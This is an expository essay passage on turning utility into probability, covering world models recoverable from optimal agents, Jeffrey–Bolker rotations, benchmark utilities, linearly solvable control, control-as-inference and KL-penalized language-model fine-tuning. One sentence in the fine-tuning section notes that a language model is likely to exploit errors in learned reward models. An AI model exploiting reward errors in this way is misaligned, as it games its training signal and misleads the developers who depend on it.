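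The proof counts policies. A policy specifies one action for each state, so with m actions and n states there are m^n policies. In almost every environment, exactly one policy is optimal, because a tie would require the transition probabilities to balance out exactly. Each policy is also optimal in the same share of environments. Take any two policies and an environment where the first is optimal. Wherever the two policies take different actions, swap the effects of those actions. The second policy now does exactly what the first one did before, so it is optimal in the new environment. This swap pairs each environment where the first policy is optimal with one where the second is. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to one of m^n equally large sets of environments, which amounts to log₂(m^n) = n log₂ m bits of information.

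The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state. The agent may maximize its total reward over a fixed number of steps, its long-run average reward, or a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less. If there is only one step, every state must be a possible starting point. The observer's initial beliefs don't have to be uniform, as long as relabeling the actions wouldn't change them. But the agent must see the whole state, act deterministically and without memory, and be exactly optimal.

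Exact optimality is a demanding condition. A table with n entries and m options per entry can hold at most n log₂ m bits, so the theorem implies that every entry in the agent's table carries as much information as it can. This is because two actions almost never have exactly the same effect when all transition probabilities are equally likely. In everyday life, many choices make almost no difference, such as which shoe to put on first. An agent could get all of these wrong and still do very well, with far less information about its environment. Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal agents to future work.

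A policy can also be optimal by luck. With ten states and four actions, a policy chosen at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of being the best one. Mutual information is measured across many possible environments, so the theorem applies to a process that reliably produces the optimal policy in whatever environment it encounters. Such a process, whether evolution, training or careful design, has to get 20 bits of information from the environment. The finished policy may be just a list of ten actions, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form a world model inside the agent would take.

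We need information theory here to measure how much the policy reveals, but not to define the goal. If we translated the rewards into code lengths, with any scale factor, the same policy would still be optimal and would still reveal 20 bits.

### Recovering a world model from a general agent

Twenty bits are a small part of what there is to know about such an environment, which has 360 independent transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues show how to recover all of these probabilities approximately, but their method requires an agent that can pursue many different goals. A typical goal is to reach certain states in a certain order, or to complete either of two such sequences. The goal's depth is the number of subgoals in the sequence.

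The assumptions are that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and acts deterministically. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is the largest fraction by which it can fall short of the best.

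Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We tell the agent to press the button 100 times, returning to the same position after each attempt, and to bet on whether the door will open at most r times or more than r times. The two bets begin with different actions, so the agent's first move shows which one it chose. If the door opens 30% of the time, a competent agent bets on "more than r" when r is 10 and on "at most r" when r is 50. By raising r one step at a time, we can find where the agent switches, which will be at about 30.

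If p is the true probability of some transition, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with a probability of ½ and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 51 and at most 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. If the agent is guaranteed only half the best possible chance of success, the bound at a depth of 51 rises to 0.14. Even an agent that fails often must therefore contain accurate information if it can handle long enough goals. Rare transitions are an exception, since the error can be large relative to their probability.

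The goals have to take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, we can't use its policy to bound any individual transition probability. Suppose button A opens the door 90% of the time and button B 80%. An agent with one attempt presses A, but it would also press A if the probabilities were 20% and 10%. This is compatible with Harwood and colleagues' theorem, which can apply to a single step, because the fact that A works better than B is information about the environment even if we don't know how well either works.

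Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on different amounts of experience and estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The average error in the estimates was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny and the agents could see all of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory to agents that see only part of their environment and to random behavior. It also requires competence at a narrower range of goals, each made up of only two different subgoals.

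Another version of the 2025 paper is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the proof's result more accurately than "need". Anyone who can question the agent about enough goals can work out how its environment behaves. This doesn't imply that the agent uses that information when it plans, and Richens and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that it does.

Still, the recovered model has an advantage over the beliefs that decision theorists usually attribute to agents. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they were maximizing expected utility according to some set of beliefs, but those beliefs may be completely wrong. Richens and colleagues point out that we may even be able to assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random. Their own method recovers the actual transition probabilities because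 it assumes that the agent succeeds in the actual environment.

The proof uses no entropies, mutual information or code lengths. It measures success by the probability of achieving a goal, and it estimates probabilities by counting how often an action has a certain result. We could give each goal its own target model and describe the agent as minimizing description length, but we would still learn about the environment from how the agent's choices change when we change the goal. Wentworth's equivalence concerns one utility function at a time. In an environment with ten states and four actions, the policy of a deterministic agent without memory that pursues a single goal can reveal at most 20 bits, however many bits the agent saves under its target model. That is far too few to determine 360 probabilities to within 0.01.

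## Where else has turning utility into probability paid off?

Decision theorists, control engineers and AI researchers have turned utilities into probabilities in different ways, and Wentworth's version has precedents other than Ortega and Braun's theorems. Some of these conversions made hard problems much easier to solve, while others mainly gave people a new way to describe them. The difference usually lies in what people assumed besides the algebra.

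### One set of preferences, several sets of beliefs

In 2009, Vladimir Nesov rewrote expected utility as a ratio of two probability measures. Take finitely many outcomes, each with a probability p(x) above zero, and shift and rescale the utilities until they are all positive and their expected value is 1. The products q(x) = p(x)u(x) are then positive and add up to one, just as probabilities do. For any event A, meaning any set of outcomes,

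EU(A) = Q(A) / P(A),

where P(A) and Q(A) are the sums of p and q over the outcomes in A. Actions are events too, since each action corresponds to the set of outcomes in which the agent takes it.

Because P and Q have the same form, we can mix them, for example by replacing P with their average and keeping Q as it is. An event whose ratio was r now has the ratio 2r/(1 + r), which rises with r, so the ranking of events stays the same. Abram Demski calls this kind of change a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, who had made a similar observation in decision theory.

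In a version of one of Demski's examples, an agent can take the left or the right path but doesn't know which of two worlds it lives in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right one to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left one to a swamp.

| Path and world | Probability | Utility | Rotated probability | Rotated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
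| Left path, Left World | 8/32 | 1.5 | 10/32 | 1.2 |
| Left path, Right World | 8/32 | 0.75 | 7/32 | 0.86 |
| Right path, Left World | 8/32 | 0.5 | 6/32 | 0.67 |
| Right path, Right World | 8/32 | 1.25 | 9/32 | 1.11 |

The rotation changes the expected utility of going left from 1.13 to 1.06 and of going right from 0.88 to 0.93, so the agent still goes left. But it also changes the agent's beliefs by making the path carry information about the world, which it didn't before. Left World now has a probability of 59% if the agent goes left and 40% if it goes right.

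Demski concludes that preferences between events don't determine beliefs. Even if we knew how the agent ranked every event, we couldn't tell which pair of columns described it. He suggests we might think of probabilities as partly measuring how much the agent cares about what happens in each world.

This lesson depends on what we let the agent compare. In the usual theory, we offer the agent gambles with stated probabilities, which rule out the rotation. Savage's axioms also rule it out, although Demski thinks they do so by "cheating". The utilities also matter, because the rotated probabilities must not be negative. If some events have arbitrarily high utilities and others arbitrarily low ones, mixing any Q into P makes some probability negative, so the preferences fix the beliefs. Demski admits that it may be absurd to require preferences between any two events, including those the agent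 can't influence.

The rotation preserves the ranking and also leaves two additive measures, so the rotated columns describe a possible agent, with beliefs that somebody could hold. Squaring every expected utility preserves the ranking too, but it doesn't generally leave two additive measures. One commenter on Nesov's post overlooked this difference in dismissing the result as trivial ("So what") because any monotonic function preserves a ranking. The transformation adds nothing to a theory of choice, but it shows what choices leave undetermined.

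Traders in financial derivatives use a related conversion every day, as a commenter on Demski's post pointed out. Suppose a boom and a recession are equally likely, but an extra dollar is worth twice as much to people in a recession. We can describe the same people as valuing all dollars equally and giving the recession a probability of 2/3. If the interest rate is zero, a contract that pays $30 only in a recession should then cost $20. This is useful because traders can infer the adjusted probabilities from market prices without knowing anyone's utilities or beliefs. It works only if prices leave no opportunity for riskless profit and people can trade enough different contracts.

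When Wentworth published his equivalence, one reader took it as an intuitive explanation of the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation. Alex Mennen, in the comments on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, didn't see the connection, and he is right that the two constructions are different. Nesov gets Q by multiplying utilities by the agent's beliefs, while Wentworth builds the target model M2 from utilities alone. In the table, changing the odds of the two worlds would change Q but not M2, so the lesson about beliefs doesn't carry over to compression.

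### The chance of meeting a target

If a utility function has a highest and a lowest value, we can rescale it to run from 0 to 1. For sums of money, where more is better, it then looks like a cumulative probability distribution, which gives the chance that some random quantity is at most x. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, take this resemblance literally and call the random quantity a benchmark. If the benchmark T is independent of the outcome X, then

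U(x) = Pr(T ≤ x) and EU = Pr(X ≥ T).

Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as maximizing the chance of doing at least as well as the benchmark.

In the three-state example, the utilities of 0, 1 and 2 become 0, ½ and 1, so the benchmark is equally likely to be the middle state or the best one. Getting the middle state for certain meets the benchmark half the time, and so does a coin flip between the worst and best states. These probabilities differ from the target model's 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. They also have no free scale factor, because setting the worst state to 0 and the best to 1 fixes both of the constants that preferences leave open.

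Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, prove that the same reading works under Savage's axioms. If an agent obeys the axioms, nobody can tell from its choices whether it is maximizing expected utility or its chance of meeting an uncertain target. They call the choice between the two languages "a question of convenience", and mostly argue that targets are more convenient. People understand targets more easily than utility functions, and an analyst can ask a client to draw a probability curve for the target, then read the utility function off it.

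Castagnoli and Li Calzi hope for more than this. Risk aversion corresponds to a concave utility function, which means a benchmark that is more likely to be low than high. They conclude that a risk-averse person "believes in Murphy's Law" and expects the worst outcomes to be the most likely. A benchmark that is probably close to someone's current wealth would make them cautious about gains and willing to take risks over losses, a pattern psychologists have often observed. These would be explanations if people had such benchmarks. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three things the benchmark might be: the value of walking away from the choice, a poorly known threshold of ruin, or what someone in that person's position could fairly expect. They add that none of these seems completely convincing to them.

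Targets make some calculations more natural. Suppose a house is worth buying if its price is reasonable, or if its location and facilities are both good. If the targets are met independently, with chances of 50%, 60% and 50%, the house has a 65% chance of being worth buying. Engineers use the same arithmetic to find the chance that a machine keeps working when some of its parts can fail. Bordley and LiCalzi propose borrowing engineers' methods for decisions with several goals. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* develops the idea and describes the resulting preferences as strategically equivalent to ordinary utility functions with several attributes, but more natural for some decisions.

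Targets can also suggest assumptions that wouldn't occur to someone thinking about utilities. Bordley and LiCalzi consider a person whose target follows a bell curve around their current wealth. If that wealth drifts randomly over time, the person should be less certain about a future target than about today's. The wider curve makes them less averse to risks over gains when they plan for the future. If the variance of the target doubles, the standard measure of risk aversion halves at every level of gain. This definite prediction comes from assuming random drift, which we could also have built into a utility function once we had thought of it.

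The two theories can rank options differently if the target may depend on the outcome. Suppose inflation is equally likely to be high or low, and an investor needs a return of 6% if it is high and 3% if it is low. One portfolio returns 5% when inflation is low and nothing when it is high, and another does the opposite. The first meets the target half the time and the second never does. But the two have the same distribution of returns, so any utility function of the return alone gives them the same expected utility. Ranking the first higher would require a utility function that also depends on inflation, and Bordley and LiCalzi think people find it easier to state a target for each situation. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) describes expected utility as the special case in which the benchmark and the option are independent.

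A further step is to let the benchmark depend on the gamble itself. A person's benchmark might become more pessimistic as the gambles on offer get more attractive, and Castagnoli and Li Calzi show that this matches an existing theory designed to explain common violations of expected utility. Such a benchmark may describe people better, but the support for it comes from experiments, not from the equivalence.

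### When exponentiating makes planning linear

Control theory has the clearest example of a change of variables that saves work. A planner usually wants to know v(s), the lowest expected total cost of reaching a goal from state s. In Bellman's equation, v(s) is the smallest possible sum of the immediate cost and the expected v of the next state. The minimum makes the equation nonlinear, so planners normally have to search over actions and repeat the calculation many times.

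Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, changes what an action is. Left alone, the system moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′|s). The controller can replace these passive probabilities with others, π(s′|s), but it pays for the change, and the price is the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones. With c(s) for the cost of being in state s, the equation becomes

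v(s) = c(s) + min over π of [D(π‖p) + Σ π(s′|s) v(s′)].

Now let z(s) = 2^(−v(s)), with all costs in bits. The expression in brackets is then the divergence of π from a distribution proportional to p(s′|s)z(s′), minus the logarithm of that distribution's normalizing sum. The controller can make this divergence zero by choosing exactly that distribution. The minimum disappears, and raising 2 to the power of minus each side gives

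z(s) = 2^(−c(s)) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′).

This equation is linear in z, which Todorov calls the desirability of a state. *Linearly Solvable Mean-Field Traffic Routing Games* (2019), which applies the method to road traffic, describes the step as "a change of variables".

Imagine a sheep in a lane with a pen at one end. From the spot nearest the pen, it wanders into the pen or to a farther spot with equal probability each minute. From the farther spot, it either comes back or stays where it is, again with equal probability. Each minute outside the pen costs 1 bit, and a dog can change the sheep's chances at the price of the KL divergence. The pen has a desirability of 1, so

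z(near) = ½ [½ · 1 + ½ z(far)],
z(far) = ½ [½ z(near) + ½ z(far)].

The solution is z(near) = 3/11 and z(far) = 1/11, or costs of 1.87 and 3.46 bits. These values give the dog's best policy. When the sheep is at the near spot, the dog raises its chance of entering the pen from 1/2 to 11/12. When the sheep is at the far spot, the dog raises its chance of moving nearer from 1/2 to 3/4. Driving the sheep straight in would have a cost of 2 bits from the near spot and 4 from the far one, because making a coin flip certain adds 1 bit.

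Linearity also lets us add solutions. If we put a second pen at the other end of the lane, a sheep at the far spot either comes back or wanders into the new pen. The near and far spots have desirabilities of 4/15 and 1/15 if only the first pen counts, and 1/15 and 4/15 if only the second does. If either pen counts, we add these to get 1/3 for both spots. The cost from the near spot is then 1.58 bits, which we couldn't get by adding or comparing the costs for each pen alone, 1.91 and 3.91 bits.

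Todorov reports that in a simulation of a car that has to climb a hill and park, his method was about 10 times faster than one standard algorithm and 100 times faster than another, with equally good results. The method also makes it easier to infer goals from behavior. Given data on how an optimal controller moves between states, one can recover the costs by minimizing a convex function, which has no false minima to trap a search. Neuroscientists have since adopted the method. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, a linear planner achieved nearly optimal costs on a decision tree with seven levels.

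All of this depends on the special penalty for control. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out that without a penalty for changing the probabilities, the controller would put all the probability on the state with the lowest cost. If the penalty took some other form, the minimum would not generally become the logarithm of a sum, and exponentiating would not make the equation linear. Hilbert Kappen found a similar linear equation in 2005 for systems that move continuously. *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) notes that his method also covers only a restricted class of problems.

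Todorov regards the KL penalty as a sensible measure of effort that excludes little. He thinks a more serious limitation is that the controller and random noise must be able to cause the same transitions. The dog can't lift the sheep over a fence that the sheep would never jump on its own, and nothing can disturb the sheep in a way that the dog couldn't counteract.

An ordinary planning problem with no KL penalty can still be solved this way, but only approximately. To find shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov made the penalty for each state so large that the KL penalty hardly mattered. After rounding, every path length was correct, and the calculation took about a fifth as long as a conventional one. If the state penalties are too large, though, the desirabilities become too small for a computer to distinguish from zero.

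The penalty on control also changes which behavior is best. The dog leaves some of the sheep's movements to chance, but it would leave almost nothing to chance if each minute outside the pen were penalized by 10 bits instead of 1. The dog's behavior therefore depends on a scale factor that an expected utility maximizer can ignore. Wentworth's agents face no penalty on control, so exponentiating their utilities doesn't make their planning easier.

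### Conditioning on success

Todorov's desirabilities behave like likelihoods, and a broader research program treats choosing actions as a problem of statistical inference. *What is value* traces the idea to early work by Gregory Cooper and Ross Shachter, who replaced reward with an extra random variable. In the modern version, each step has a variable that records whether the agent "succeeded", and the probability of success is the exponential of the reward. With rewards r in bits,

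Pr(success | state, action) = 2^r.

Since a probability can't exceed 1, the rewards can't be positive, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020) notes that we can always shift bounded rewards so that none are. The probability of succeeding at every step of a sequence is then 2 to the power of the total reward. To choose actions, we suppose that the agent succeeded at every step and infer which actions it probably took.

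When the agent knows exactly what each action will do, conditioning on success favors sequences with high total reward. But when the results are partly random, it can make the agent too optimistic, as if it could count on being lucky. Suppose a safe action has a reward of −1, so its probability of success is 1/2. A risky action has a reward of 0 or −10 with equal probability, so its probability of success is slightly above 1/2. Inference therefore rates the two about equally, although the risky action has an average reward of −5.

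Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that a generalized form of reinforcement learning is equivalent to exact inference if the environment is deterministic and to variational inference if it is random. Variational inference looks for the best approximation within a limited family of distributions. Here the family lets the agent choose its actions but not change how the environment responds to them. In both cases, the agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions random.

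Levine sees considerable value in this for designing algorithms, because statisticians have many tools for approximate inference and ways to extend their models. The research has produced useful algorithms. Even the critics O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, agree that these perform well when exploration isn't the main difficulty.

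They object to the word "posterior" because it suggests that the agent's probabilities reflect its uncertainty about which action is best. In their example with N actions, the first always gives a reward of 1, the second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the others all give slightly less than 1. An agent that will face this choice many times should try the second action once, because it loses 3 relative to the first action if the reward is −2, but gains an extra 1 every time from then on if the reward is 2.

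Suppose there are 100 actions and the two possibilities for the second action are equally likely. The second action then has a 50% chance of being the best, but its expected reward is 0, while every other action has an expected reward of about 1. If the agent picks actions in proportion to the exponential of their expected rewards (in natural units), it tries the second action only about 0.4% of the time, so it needs about 270 attempts on average to discover that action's reward. An agent more sensitive to reward would take even longer. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that picks each action with the probability that it is the best, would try the second action half the time.

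O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning was already an inference problem, because an agent in an unknown environment has to learn from what it observes. Solving it exactly takes too much computation in all but the simplest cases. Exponentiating rewards avoids this difficulty by leaving out the agent's uncertainty, so the result has the form of Bayesian inference without its usual meaning. They show that a small modification, equivalent to a method called K-learning, takes the uncertainty into account and provably performs well. Rewriting the expected rewards could not have supplied that missing information.

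### Fine-tuning a language model

The conversion has also become important in training language models. Developers often begin with a base model π₀ that has learned to imitate text, and then adjust it to produce text that scores highly on some reward r. In a widely used recipe, they also penalize the new model π for moving away from the base model, so that it maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − λ D(π‖π₀),

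where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model reweights the base model by the exponential of the reward:

π*(x) = π₀(x) 2^(r(x)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one step. Substituting π* into the objective gives J(π) = λ log₂ Z − λ D(π‖π*), and Z doesn't depend on π, so the best choice is to make the divergence from π* zero.

Suppose the base model gives one of three replies, with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the weights are ½, ½ and 1, so the best model gives the replies with probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½. Its average reward is 1.25 and its penalty is 0.25, so it scores 1. The unchanged base model scores 0.75. A model that always gives the best reply has a reward of 2 but also a penalty of 2, so it scores 0.

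If the base model had given all three replies equally often, π* would have been Wentworth's target model for these rewards, with probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. So this formula generalizes that model by adding a baseline. But the fine-tuned model minimizes a divergence, while Wentworth's utility maximizer would give the best reply every time.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this difference is essential. They treat the base model as a prior, the exponentiated reward as evidence, and π* as the posterior. Without the penalty, the best model would produce only the text with the highest reward. They call this "distribution collapse" and cite losses of fluency and variety in tasks from translation to writing code. A perfect reward wouldn't prevent it. If one story really were the best, the model would write only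 that story, and people want a model that can write others too.

One can also describe the penalty as part of the reward, and this is what Korbak and colleagues think hides its purpose. The combined reward for a text is

r(x) − λ log₂ [π(x)/π₀(x)],

which falls as the model becomes more likely to produce that text. It is therefore not a utility function of texts in the usual sense, since the value of a text depends on the policy that produces it. The formula is correct, but nothing in the idea of maximizing reward explains why anyone would want this particular reward. If the aim is to match a posterior, the penalty follows.

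They support this with two comparisons. Maximizing reward alone leads to collapse, while minimizing a divergence alone works well. For the second, they cite a method that minimizes the reversed divergence, D(π*‖π), and gets comparable results. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the success and that calling the procedure reinforcement learning is "just a redescription". These comparisons are a good reason to think the penalty matters, but they don't show that we need to call it Bayesian. A developer might want the same penalty simply because learned reward models contain errors, which a language model is likely to exploit if it strays too far from ordinary text.

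The Bayesian description is more clearly useful for separating the choice of which distribution we want from the choice of how to approximate it. Suppose a chatbot must never swear but should otherwise talk as before. The target is the base model's distribution with texts that contain swearing removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. We can train a model toward this target, or leave the base model alone and discard any reply that contains swearing. If the results are bad, we can ask whether we chose the wrong target or approximated the right one poorly.

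Korbak and colleagues admit that their view gives little guidance on practical settings. They also mention that it hadn't explained why average reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the base model. The formula for π* gives this relationship in the simple case where the rewards of the base model's texts follow a bell curve. If the curve's standard deviation is σ, the best model gains exactly σ√(2D) in average reward, where D is its divergence from the base model in nats. But this compares the best models for different penalties, and a model in the middle of training may not be the best one for any penalty.

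In practice, the penalty may matter less than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the equivalence but reports that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. For the same divergence, the penalties raised the score on the learned reward but did not improve results by the true standard. The standard training algorithm also itself limits how far the model moves at each step.

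By 2025 and 2026, the equivalence itself had become routine. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (December 2025) presents control-as-inference as a special case of active inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the formula for π* only "for completeness", and builds on the result to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents. The three replies illustrate how sampling can target π*. If we keep the first with probability ¼, the second with probability ½ and the third always, and ask for a new reply after each rejection, the replies we keep have probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½. Training the best possible model would give the same probabilities, but here the base model is unchanged.
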